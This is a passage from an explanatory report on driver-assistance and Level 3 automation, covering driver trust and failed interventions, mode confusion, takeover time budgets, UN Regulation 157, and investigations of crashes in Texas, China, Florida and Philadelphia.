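Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. The type of object made little difference, with 8 of 30 drivers hitting the car and 13 of 46 hitting the bag. Requiring drivers to keep hold of the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it.

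Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers must understand that they need to act, and that looking at the threat or holding the wheel does not replace that understanding. They recommend that carmakers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists and needs an active driver.

The drivers' responses support this reading. Pipkorn and colleagues noted from the videos when each driver first appeared surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. They also asked drivers afterwards how far they had trusted the automation to handle the object. High-trust and low-trust drivers appeared surprised at about the same point, a little over seven seconds before reaching the object, so both groups had noticed something unusual by then. But the median low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and the median high-trust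 driver only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, that difference is about 16 metres.

All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and about half of them never began to steer. Ninety-five percent said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them about this kind of limit.

Waiting is reasonable if the car normally brakes by itself, because a driver who steps in every time gets little use from the automation. But the driver can only tell that the car won't brake this time by noticing that it hasn't yet, and the car gets closer to the obstacle while the driver makes sure. The approach is also hard to judge by eye at first, because the obstacle's apparent size grows slowly. At 70 km/h, a stopped car 60 metres away takes about 1.5 seconds to double in apparent size. It doubles again in the next 0.8 seconds, which leaves another 0.8 seconds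 before impact.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake tolerate more of this growth before acting. They cite an earlier experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning. Drivers using it braked later for a slowing vehicle than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic.

The 28 percent figure is hard to apply directly to motorways because the participants knew they were in a study, there was no other traffic, and two researchers were sitting in the back. The drivers may reasonably have assumed that the researchers would not let them be hurt, and hitting a rubbish bag posed little threat anyway. They also rated their trust after the event, when those who had just hit an inflatable car could easily explain it by saying they thought the system would stop. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust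 and crashing as an association, not proof of cause.

Inattention also played some part. About 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the object just before the crash, but they may have understood the situation less well when it appeared. Even so, the study is strong evidence that a driver can pass every check a car can make, with eyes forward and hands on the wheel, and still not intervene.

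The lack of benefit from holding the wheel seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which hands-on drivers reacted faster to silent failures. The type of failure may explain the difference. A driver with a hand on the wheel can feel the car steer the wrong way and resist it, but gets no such cue when the car continues straight towards an obstacle, because the wheel doesn't move.

### How drivers lose track of the mode

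Drivers who understand every function can still be wrong about which ones are active, a mistake known as mode confusion. A driver who thinks the automation is off when it is on will usually be surprised, for instance when the car holds its speed after they lift their foot off the accelerator. Believing it is on when it is off is more dangerous, because nobody may be steering.

Drivers of modern cars have many modes to keep track of. In the Mach-E, BlueCruise can be in its hands-on or hands-free mode, with automatic emergency braking on or off. The driver can also switch on Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the set speed to the posted limit. Together these settings allow eight combinations with BlueCruise engaged. If a work zone has a lower speed limit but no narrowed or closed lanes, for example, the car takes account of the limit only when Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control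 is on. A driver who mistakenly thinks it is on will wait for the car to slow. The NTSB could not have determined afterwards from the car's data whether it was on, because none of the recorders logged this.

Drivers may also change the mode without meaning to. If a driver in BlueCruise's hands-free mode presses the accelerator to overtake and goes above 80 mph, the system switches to the hands-on mode. The icon on the instrument panel changes, but the first warning about missing steering input comes after 15 seconds. At 80 mph the car travels more than 500 metres in that time, and the driver may not know that the system now requires hands on the wheel.

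Partial cancellation is harder to notice than a complete shutdown. When lane markings disappear, lane centring may stop while cruise control keeps working. The car holds its speed and, on a straight road, stays roughly in its lane for a while, so nothing feels different until the next bend. In the IIHS experiment with the E-Class display, most volunteers without training struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. Many of those with training could tell, but often could not explain why it had stopped. The volunteers were watching videos and answering direct questions about the system's status, whereas a driver on the road has to notice the change without being asked, although the feel of the wheel may help.

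Similar warnings add to the difficulty. The Mach-E uses a visual message and a chime both to warn of a collision and to alert a driver who has looked away from the road. A driver who is looking away hears the sound first and has to work out whether it means danger ahead or is only a reminder.

The car's monitoring of the driver can also be wrong. A Tesla user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described resting a hand on the wheel while the car reported no pressure and prepared to switch the system off. The driver believed this met the car's requirement, so had no reason to expect the automation to stop.

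Researchers have recorded mode confusion on real roads. During drives in a Tesla Model X for *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, an experimenter asked one driver to turn Autopilot back on after a winding stretch. The driver was surprised to learn that it was off, then thought they had probably turned it off themselves. Eight groups (44 percent) discussed problems with the automation's design, but that figure includes complaints other than mode confusion. The paper mentions weak audio warnings as one proposed cause of such mistakes and suggests that passengers were a further distraction.

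A status light is of limited use to a driver who is looking elsewhere. In the experiment reported in *Adaptive automation*, the car could take control automatically while drivers were changing a CD, and a bar in the middle of the dashboard showed whether it had done so. The researchers recognised that drivers would find the bar hard to follow because changing the CD already required them to look away from it.

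Signals that use senses besides sight may work better. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, had people drive a simulator in which the partial automation suspended itself unexpectedly. Some had a basic visual display, and others had an interface that signalled the automation's limits through several senses. The multisensory interface made drivers more aware of the mode, but the benefit depended on the situation. It also increased trust, which would be a drawback if it led drivers to wait longer before acting. Drivers may also switch off audible alerts, which IIHS notes they often find annoying.

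### The crash in Katy, Texas

To show that mode confusion caused a crash, investigators need to know what the car was doing and what the driver believed it was doing. Vehicle data can establish only the first. A crash on 19 June 2026 in Katy, near Houston, illustrates the difficulty. A Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

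The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). On 15 July the NTSB published a preliminary report that found the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McClenagan notes in *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026) that the report corroborated what Harris County law enforcement had already found.

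The finding is good evidence that the software did not set the speed. The data do not support the claim that the automation accelerated towards the house by itself while the driver sat passively.

But the driver's statement and the NTSB's finding could both be true. The software may have been on until the driver pressed the pedal, in which case the driver could truthfully say afterwards that they had been using it. "On" is also imprecise for a system that a driver can override without switching it off. As the Ford example shows, pressing the accelerator can change one function and leave others running.

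A fully pressed accelerator does not show why the driver pressed it. The driver may have meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal, which also happens in cars with no automation. The driver may also have pressed it deliberately or because of a medical problem. Another possibility is mode confusion, in which the driver believed that the software was still controlling the speed or would step in despite the pedal. The public findings do not distinguish between these explanations. A driver's statement to police after a fatal crash is weak evidence for any of them, because memory of such moments is unreliable and the driver has a strong interest in the answer.

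It would help to know when the software was last in control, what the screen showed and which sounds the car made in the final seconds. Pedal positions before the surge could show whether the driver had just tried to brake. A driver who had rested both feet on the floor for several minutes might also have been more likely to hit the wrong pedal, but that is speculation without a comparison with manual driving.

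Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing the driver and Tesla, according to KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is also examining the crash. By July, the NTSB had not determined a cause, and it does not appear to have published further findings by early December. Its investigation of the two Ford crashes took about two years.

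## How many seconds a driver has and how many a driver needs

A driver who knows exactly which functions are on, and what they can do, still needs time to take the car back. At Level 3 the system gives notice with a takeover request. The time from that request to the point where the system reaches its limit is the time budget. The driver uses up part of it before making a first deliberate steering or braking input (the takeover time). Only the rest, the takeover buffer, is left for finishing the manoeuvre:

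time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h issues a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach a blocked lane, which is 233 metres away. A driver who begins to brake after 3 seconds has 133 metres left and can stop with firm braking. A driver who begins after 5 seconds has 67 metres left and needs to brake about as hard as a car can on a dry road.

### The steps of a takeover

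The table follows a driver who is reading when the request comes.

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Hears, sees or feels the signal | Eyes leave the book |
| Drop the other task | Puts the book down | Hands start to move |
| Look up | Turns to the road | First fixation on the road |
| Reach the controls | Takes the wheel, finds the pedals | Hand on wheel, foot on pedal |
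| Understand the scene | Works out where other vehicles are and how fast they are moving | Glances at the mirrors |
| Choose | Decides to brake, change lanes or simply drive on | Nothing directly |
| Act | Steers or brakes | Wheel angle or pedal position passes a threshold |
| Steady the car | Settles into a lane and a speed | Lane position and speed stop fluctuating |

These steps overlap, and drivers can take them out of order. For example, a driver may put a hand on the wheel before looking at the road.

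Takeover time ends when the driver acts, but researchers don't agree on what counts as acting. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers. The most common thresholds were a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel and a brake pedal pressed 10 percent of the way down. Other researchers used steering thresholds from a quarter of a degree to 10 degrees, so two laboratories could report different takeover times for the same manoeuvre. In 30 of the papers, researchers measured how long drivers took to switch the automation off, which a driver may do with a button before deciding anything about the traffic.

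The last step, steadying the car, can take much longer than all the others. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, cites an earlier experiment in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to do this after resuming control. At 120 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

### How long drivers take to act

In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues ran a simulator experiment that set the pattern for many later ones. They gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h a time budget of either 5 or 7 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that the drivers with 5 seconds acted after 2.10 seconds on average and those with 7 seconds after 2.89. Drivers given two more seconds therefore took about 0.8 seconds longer to act and had about 1.2 seconds more left afterwards.

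A shorter takeover time is therefore not necessarily better. Drivers given less time to take over act sooner because they have to, and they tend to overreact. Later experiments commonly gave drivers seven seconds, although Gold and colleagues had found that drivers with that much time were still poorly aware of the traffic around them.

The largest collection of results is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 520 takeover cases from 129 studies. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the average of the means was 2.72 seconds. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers asked drivers to do. Drivers respond quickly when they have to avoid a crash, but may finish what they are reading first if they have no urgent reason to take over.

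Traffic and other activities make smaller differences. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated in the Liang review, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added no more than 0.4 seconds, and older drivers took about as long as younger ones. But in another experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

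Eriksson and Stanton studied non-emergency takeovers, in which drivers were asked to take control and chose when to do so. According to Pampel and colleagues, drivers in the study who had been reading a magazine responded more slowly than those who had not, but steered about as steadily afterwards. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton concluded that 7 seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

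### Acting before understanding

A driver can grab the steering wheel almost by reflex. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed, however difficult the traffic was. Understanding the traffic takes longer, and how much longer depends on what is on the road.

Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured how quickly people build up situation awareness. Thirty-four participants watched traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds, then placed cars on a screen to show each car's position and speed. Their sense of how many cars were around them improved with longer clips and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds, roughly three to four times the average takeover time.

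In a second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a stop. They had to choose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and not taking over. Even after watching for 9 seconds, they chose correctly in only 75 percent of the hazardous scenes. When they had just 1 second, the hazard ahead kept them from checking the rear-view mirror, so they were less aware of the surrounding traffic.

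On a motorway, a driver who looks up, sees a stopped car and immediately swerves may steer into a vehicle they have not had time to notice. Braking requires less information, although a driver who brakes hard without checking the mirror may surprise the driver behind.

Lu's participants were watching videos at a computer, and people can drive safely without knowing the position and speed of every nearby car. The 7 to 12 seconds therefore measure how long people take to form a full picture of the traffic, not the minimum time needed for every takeover. But a driver who responds within 2 seconds can still choose badly because they haven't had time to form that picture.

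More notice helps with such decisions. Pampel and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers approaching a closed lane changed lanes in better time with 8 seconds' notice than with 4, although 4 seconds was generally enough for basic control of the car. In their own simulator study, 16 people had either 5 or 50 seconds' notice and could not take over before that time was up. With 50 seconds, they controlled their speed better during the first minute of manual driving and were more appropriately aware of their surroundings.

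### The drivers behind the average

An average takeover time is a poor basis for a time budget because takeover times are skewed. Researchers repeatedly find that many drivers respond fairly quickly while some take far longer.

An invented example shows the effect of the long tail. It assumes that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a standard long-tailed curve, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is about 2.8 seconds, so with a budget of 7 seconds the average driver has a buffer of about 4.2 seconds, which looks comfortable. The table gives the results for the whole group at 120 km/h.

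| Time budget | Distance at 120 km/h | Drivers with no input before the limit | Drivers with a buffer under 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 167 m | 8% | 97% |
| 7 seconds | 233 m | 2% | 36% |
| 10 seconds | 333 m | 0.3% | 4% |

With the 7-second budget, one driver in 50 reaches the blocked lane without having made any meaningful control input, and more than a third (including that one in 50) have under 4 seconds to complete the manoeuvre. Four seconds matters because, in an experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, it was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the rate the researchers had set in advance, out of four tested, from 3 to 6 seconds.

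The example assumes that people respond equally fast whatever the time budget. Real drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so a longer budget would help somewhat less than the table implies, though it would still help the slowest drivers most.

### From the simulator to the road

Most of these times come from driving simulators, so they may not apply to real roads. Researchers usually compare them with a 2019 study by Favarò and colleagues, which covered 1,143 takeovers in real cars. The mean time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the Zhang meta-analysis.

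*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) explains that the 1.14-second figure came from field tests that four manufacturers conducted in California. Such programmes use test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and intervene, rather than ordinary drivers. They resemble the Uber operator in Tempe more than an owner who has been watching a film. The figure may show how fast a person reacts when already paying attention, and it would be a mistake to give private owners a shorter time budget because of it.

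Simulators could bias the results in either direction. Participants may respond more slowly because nobody can get hurt, or faster because they know a takeover is coming. In a 2025 experiment at Delft University of Technology, participants practised for ten minutes and then did nine takeovers, each starting 30 to 60 seconds after the automation came on. By contrast, a car owner who has to take over may have been reading for 40 minutes, after four similar trips with no takeover requests.

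The simulator results are less trustworthy for setting the number of seconds in a regulation than for comparisons, such as whether people do better with 7 seconds than with 5. Recordings of private owners responding to takeover requests in traffic would be better evidence, but they are hard to collect while so few people own a Level 3 car.

### How much time is enough

Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended in 11 experiments, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Ten of the experiments also reported takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds. Subtracting the typical takeover time from the recommended budget in each of these ten left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. This suggests that drivers need most of the budget for what they do after their first input.

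The 6-second figure is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. One experiment, which recommended 15 seconds, contributes a buffer of almost 12 seconds, and without it the average falls to about 5.3. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A researcher who tests only 4 and 7 seconds and finds 7 better learns that 4 is too short, but not whether 9 would be better still.

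*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested buffers directly in the Delft experiment. It had 57 people take over at 100 km/h, 7 seconds before they would reach a crash scene in their lane. The safest and most comfortable takeovers had buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds. But everyone had the same 7-second budget, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds meant only that the driver had acted within 1 to 2 seconds. Those drivers may have done well because they were quick or skilled, or because the situation was easy. The result therefore does not establish that a slower driver would do equally well with a bigger budget and the same buffer.

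Heavier traffic made the fixed time budget less adequate in that experiment. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt more at risk. A memory task before the takeover had weaker effects. It also brought drivers closer to a collision but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

Liang and colleagues argue in their review that more warning time improves outcomes up to a point, then makes them worse. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request to take over for a false alarm and go back to the film. In one experiment they cite, people with a 9-second interval gave more attention to their other task than people with a 7-second interval.

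The downward half of this curve has much less support than the upward half. Liang and colleagues drew it as a qualitative proposal, still to be measured, and they expect a longer time budget to reduce mostly efficiency and the quality of the driver's experience, while safety stays high. Drivers' preferences also differ, since older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The 50-second notice in the Pampel experiment also did more good than harm, although those drivers could not take over early and had no hazard to respond to. A long notice is probably safe if the driver can tell what it is for.

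### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

One international rule, UN Regulation 157, sets a number of seconds. It governs automated lane keeping systems, a type of Level 3 system for motorways. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

The regulation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) calls the takeover request a transition demand. After issuing the demand, the car must keep driving. It may slow down but normally may not stop. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds, and the car's own screens must stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which ends in a standstill. The manoeuvre may not begin until at least 10 seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once.

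The 10 seconds are the minimum time the car must normally wait before it starts to stop by itself, not a countdown to a collision. If the system knows about a limit in advance, such as the end of a permitted stretch of road, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed that the regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the minimum-risk manoeuvre should normally use, takes another 163 metres. If the car holds its speed while waiting for the driver, it has to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before the limit. At 60 km/h, the top speed in the regulation's original version, about 200 metres is enough.

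In an unplanned event, however, the car does not have to issue the demand until it detects the problem. To compensate, the regulation makes the system, not the driver, responsible for handling immediate danger. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates, and it may not end an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of a collision has passed, unless the driver switches the system off.

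This arrangement is much safer than a bare 10-second deadline, but it gives drivers a reason not to respond quickly. The car makes a controlled stop if the driver does nothing, whereas a driver who seizes the wheel after 2 seconds loses the car's protection before understanding the traffic. The regulation partly guards against this. Taking hold of the wheel in response to a demand switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Steering or braking firmly enough while holding the wheel can also switch it off. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze cannot confirm that the driver has noticed a lorry in the next lane.

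Because stopping in a motorway lane is risky, systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and may be able to reach the hard shoulder. Liability for a crash during the 10 seconds is a separate legal question.

According to Liang, Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers 10 seconds to take over. Most people in the experiments acted well within that time, and it falls within Lu's range for forming a full picture of the traffic. Ten seconds is therefore a defensible minimum for a driver who is awake and starts looking immediately, but it leaves little time for someone who needs several seconds to put down a laptop.

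### Adapting the budget and staging the warning

If drivers vary so much, the car could give different drivers different amounts of time. An adaptive system would predict the takeover time from what it knows about the driver and the traffic, add a fixed buffer and issue the request accordingly. With a 6-second buffer, it might allow 8.5 seconds for a driver who is looking at the road and 10.5 for one who is reading. (The predictions of 2.5 and 4.5 seconds are invented.)

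Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals are the best-tested source of data for predicting how long a driver will take to respond. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are promising, but they are sensitive to lighting and to anything that blocks the view. The buffer also has to cover prediction errors. If the car predicts 2.5 seconds and the driver takes 5.5, the error uses up half of a 6-second buffer.

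A car can give its driver extra seconds only if it can identify its limit that much earlier. At 120 km/h, it travels 350 metres in ten and a half seconds. A digital map can show the end of a motorway that far ahead, and perhaps long-standing roadworks, but not a ladder that has just fallen off a van. Liang excludes such sudden events from adaptive budgets and leaves them to automatic fallback, much as Bainbridge recommended for failures that unfold too fast for people.

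Another approach is to split the warning in two. In Lu's final experiment, 41 people drove a simulator towards zebra crossings. In one condition, drivers got a request to watch the road 12 seconds before each crossing. They got a second request, to take over, only if pedestrians stepped out, 5 seconds before the car would have hit them. In the other condition, drivers got only the takeover request. The early request made drivers look at the road, and they then handled the takeovers better and reported less workload and more trust in the system.

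Splitting the warning deals with the worry about false alarms, because a driver who looks up and finds an empty crossing has done exactly what the car requested. It would work less well if the requests came every few minutes, since drivers might learn to ignore them. It also cannot help where the car has no advance sign of trouble.

The form of the signal matters, though less than its timing. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers who had been watching a video had a mean takeover time of 2.42 seconds after a purely visual request. Adding sound and vibration cut this to 1.95 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in the time saved.

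A driver also has to perceive a signal before responding to it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, added a puff of peppermint to the usual beep. Drivers reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 trials when the experimenters' cue to release it came with the beep, and in only 2 of 8 when the cue came 3 seconds earlier. The study had 18 participants and lost many trials, so it can't rank the designs. But it illustrates that a person can perceive a warning seconds after the car sends it.

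### When no request comes

All of this assumes that the car knows it needs help. In a silent failure it does not, and the driver's time starts only when the driver notices. Lu classes this as a mandatory transition that the driver has to initiate. The time that remains is:

usable time = time from the first visible sign to the limit − time the driver takes to notice

To notice a problem, the driver must both see the stopped car or the drifting lane line and realise that the automation will not deal with it. In the Volvo test-track experiment, many drivers saw the obstacle but waited for their car to act.

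Steering errors can leave even less time than stationary obstacles. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If the system lets it drift sideways at half a metre per second, it crosses the line in 1.6 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time after an explicit request. A driver who glances down for 2 seconds as the drift begins will look up to find the car already over the line.

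Some automation errors are wrong decisions rather than failures to detect something. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Teslas that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights, while Full Self-Driving was on. The agency set out to examine whether drivers had any warning of what the car was about to do and whether they had enough time to respond.

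Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 system to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control. If the system misses one, a driver who is reading has no usable time to respond.

### The crash near Tongling

A crash in China on the night of 29 March 2025 shows that a fast response may achieve little. A Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, and caught fire. Shen reported in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that three university students died. The car was using navigate-on-autopilot, a Level 2 function.

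Nearly everything known about the timing comes from data that Xiaomi published on 1 April. According to Fortune (2025), the driver assistance had been on for less than 20 minutes, and the car had earlier issued alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel. Zhu explains in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* that roadworks had changed the expressway's layout and redirected traffic. The car approached the roadworks at 116 km/h.

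Carscoops gives 10:44:24 p.m. as the start of the final sequence. According to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, the car warned of an obstacle ahead, the driver took over within a second, and the car hit the barrier about three seconds later, still travelling at 97 km/h. Accounts of the handover differ slightly. SpaceDaily reported that the car handed control to the driver, while TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* (2025) describes the driver taking over and trying to slow down.

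On these figures, the time budget was about 4 seconds, the takeover time no more than 1 second and the buffer about 3 seconds. Judged only by takeover time, the usual measure, this was an excellent takeover, much faster than the 2.72-second average.

The timings are too coarse to show whether anyone could have stopped the car. If the driver took over 3 seconds before the crash, the barrier was then about 90 metres away, and immediate braking at 8 metres per second squared (very hard braking, on a dry road) would have stopped the car in about 65 metres. If the interval was 2 seconds, the car would still have hit the barrier at about 35 km/h under the same braking. The car actually slowed by only 19 km/h. After one second in control, at night and in an altered road layout, the driver may well have been trying to work out where to steer.

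A driver who was watching the road might have seen the roadworks before the warning and slowed down without being told, as Level 2 requires. The earlier hands-off alerts suggest that this driver was relying heavily on the system, but they don't show where the driver was looking in the final seconds. Investigators would need that information, along with the positions of the roadwork signs and the distance at which the barriers became visible, to judge how much time the driver had.

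The Tongling authorities set up an investigation team, which does not appear to have published its findings. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s to fix a flaw in their assisted driving with a remote software update. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the update as a response to the crash and attributes the crash to the system's limited ability to recognise and handle the situation. This is the database's own classification, not the result of an investigation.

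## Use in conditions the system was not designed for

Roadworks at night, like those near Tongling, are only one of the conditions in which private owners use automation. An airline decides which routes its crews fly, in what weather and after how much rest, but a carmaker has no such control once it has sold a car. The owner can use the automation on a country road in fog or after a double shift, or lend the car to someone who has never seen the system.

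Across a large fleet, even very rare conditions come up daily. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, quotes a company post saying that its cars cover half a million miles worldwide every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day, including manual driving. If only one mile in a million has fog or dust thick enough to block a camera's view, Teslas drive about 200 such miles every day. Tesla presented the figure as a reason for confidence that its software can cope with rare situations.

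### Limits in the manual and limits in the software

A carmaker may state a system's operational design domain without enforcing it. If the manual says to use lane centring only on motorways, but the system engages on any road with painted lines, the carmaker is relying entirely on the owner to observe the limit. A carmaker enforces a limit by designing the car to check the condition and, if it is not met, prevent the system from engaging, cap the speed or return control to the driver.

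The 2022 Mustang Mach-E had both kinds of limit, but for some conditions it had none. The table is based on the NTSB's description of BlueCruise.

| Condition | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Road outside the mapped highways | Refused hands-free mode, allowed hands-on mode |
| No visible lane markings | Refused both modes |
| Cruise speed above 80 mph | Refused hands-free mode, allowed hands-on mode up to 113 mph |
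| No active subscription | Refused hands-free mode |
| Work zone with a lower speed limit | Allowed both modes, unless lane closures or narrow lanes interfered |
| Speed above the posted limit | Allowed both modes |
| Emergency braking switched off | Allowed both modes |
| Drunk or drowsy driver | Allowed both modes (the camera looked only for distraction) |

The software blocked hands-free driving when a driver's subscription had lapsed but not when the driver had been drinking, partly because a subscription is easy to check, while sobriety has to be inferred from indirect signs. But difficulty can't explain every gap in the table. The car already had data on the posted speed limit and on whether emergency braking was on, and Ford could have made hands-free driving depend on both.

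### Two crossing lorries in Florida

The argument over enforcement began with a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across US Highway 27A. The car went under the trailer, and its driver was killed. Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways that traffic joins and leaves by ramps. This highway had a central reservation, but side roads crossed it, and Autopilot could not reliably recognise a vehicle crossing its path. The system had been on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total.

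In 2017 the NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention caused by relying too much on the car's automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting drivers use it against Tesla's own guidance. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to verify that carmakers had done so. By February 2020 the other five had replied, but Tesla had not formally replied.

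By then a very similar crash had happened at Delray Beach, also in Florida. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit a lorry that was crossing a highway with a 55 mph limit, and again the Tesla's driver died. He had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds earlier, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for most of that time. This is more like the immediate change that Morando and colleagues saw in Tesla owners than a vigilance decrement.

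Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable. This is coherent, since an attentive driver can brake for a crossing lorry on any road. But it means the limit has no effect when the driver is inattentive, which is when it would matter. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot among the factors contributing to the crash.

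Carmakers have since taken different approaches. General Motors has confined Super Cruise to mapped highways since its launch in 2017, and Ford later did the same with hands-free BlueCruise. Tesla mostly extended what its software could do, until Full Self-Driving was attempting junctions and city streets. Extending the software is a legitimate alternative, because a system that handles crossing traffic well no longer needs to be kept off roads that have it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add checks and alerts for using the older Autopilot away from controlled-access highways, though drivers could still switch it on there.

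### A work zone at 3:16 in the morning

The fatal Philadelphia crash happened on a highway that Ford had approved for hands-free driving. Early on 3 March 2024 a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E north on Interstate 95. The car's registered owner shared her surname, and the NTSB could not determine how much experience she had with the car.

The road was dry, but this stretch was in a long-term work zone. The state had shifted the lanes, narrowed them from 12 feet to 11 and cut the speed limit from 55 mph to 45. Signs at four points over the last mile showed the lower limit. The lanes were still wide enough for hands-free mode, and the car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph.

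A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Shortly before the Ford arrived, another driver had swerved around the two cars, lost control and hit the barriers. So the hazard was difficult to avoid even for someone who saw it in time to steer. The table gives the Ford's data for the last two minutes.

| Time before impact | Speed | Driver's gaze, as recorded | BlueCruise |
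|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 53 s | 77 mph | Off the road | Available but not engaged |
| 1 min 43 s | 78 mph | On the road | Hands-on mode |
| 1 min 26 s | 78 mph | On the road | Hands-free mode |
| 26 s | 71 mph | Not determined; alert to look at the road | Hands-free mode |
| 23 s | 71 mph | On the road | Hands-free mode |
| Impact | 72 mph | On the road | Hands-free mode |

At 3:16 a.m. the Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Neither the Ford driver nor the car had braked or steered. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver was getting out. Both died, and the Ford driver had minor injuries.

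Emergency braking was on, but the software first registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres ahead. It gave the detection a confidence score of zero, and braking required a score of five. It requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second.

The driver told police she had been in "auto drive" mode at no more than 64 mph, and acknowledged drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours later measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum. A separate blood test, at an unrecorded time, measured 0.078 grams per decilitre and detected THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at a blood level of 0.08 within two hours of driving. Serum readings run somewhat higher than blood readings, but her body had been clearing alcohol for more than three hours before the hospital test, so her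 level at the time of the crash was probably well over the limit.

The evidence that she was using a phone is less direct. Her last recorded call was nine minutes before the crash, and police could not download the phone's data. But a picture taken by the car's camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object with curved edges near the top of the steering wheel. The software rated her as attentive throughout the last five seconds because it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held between her and the road.

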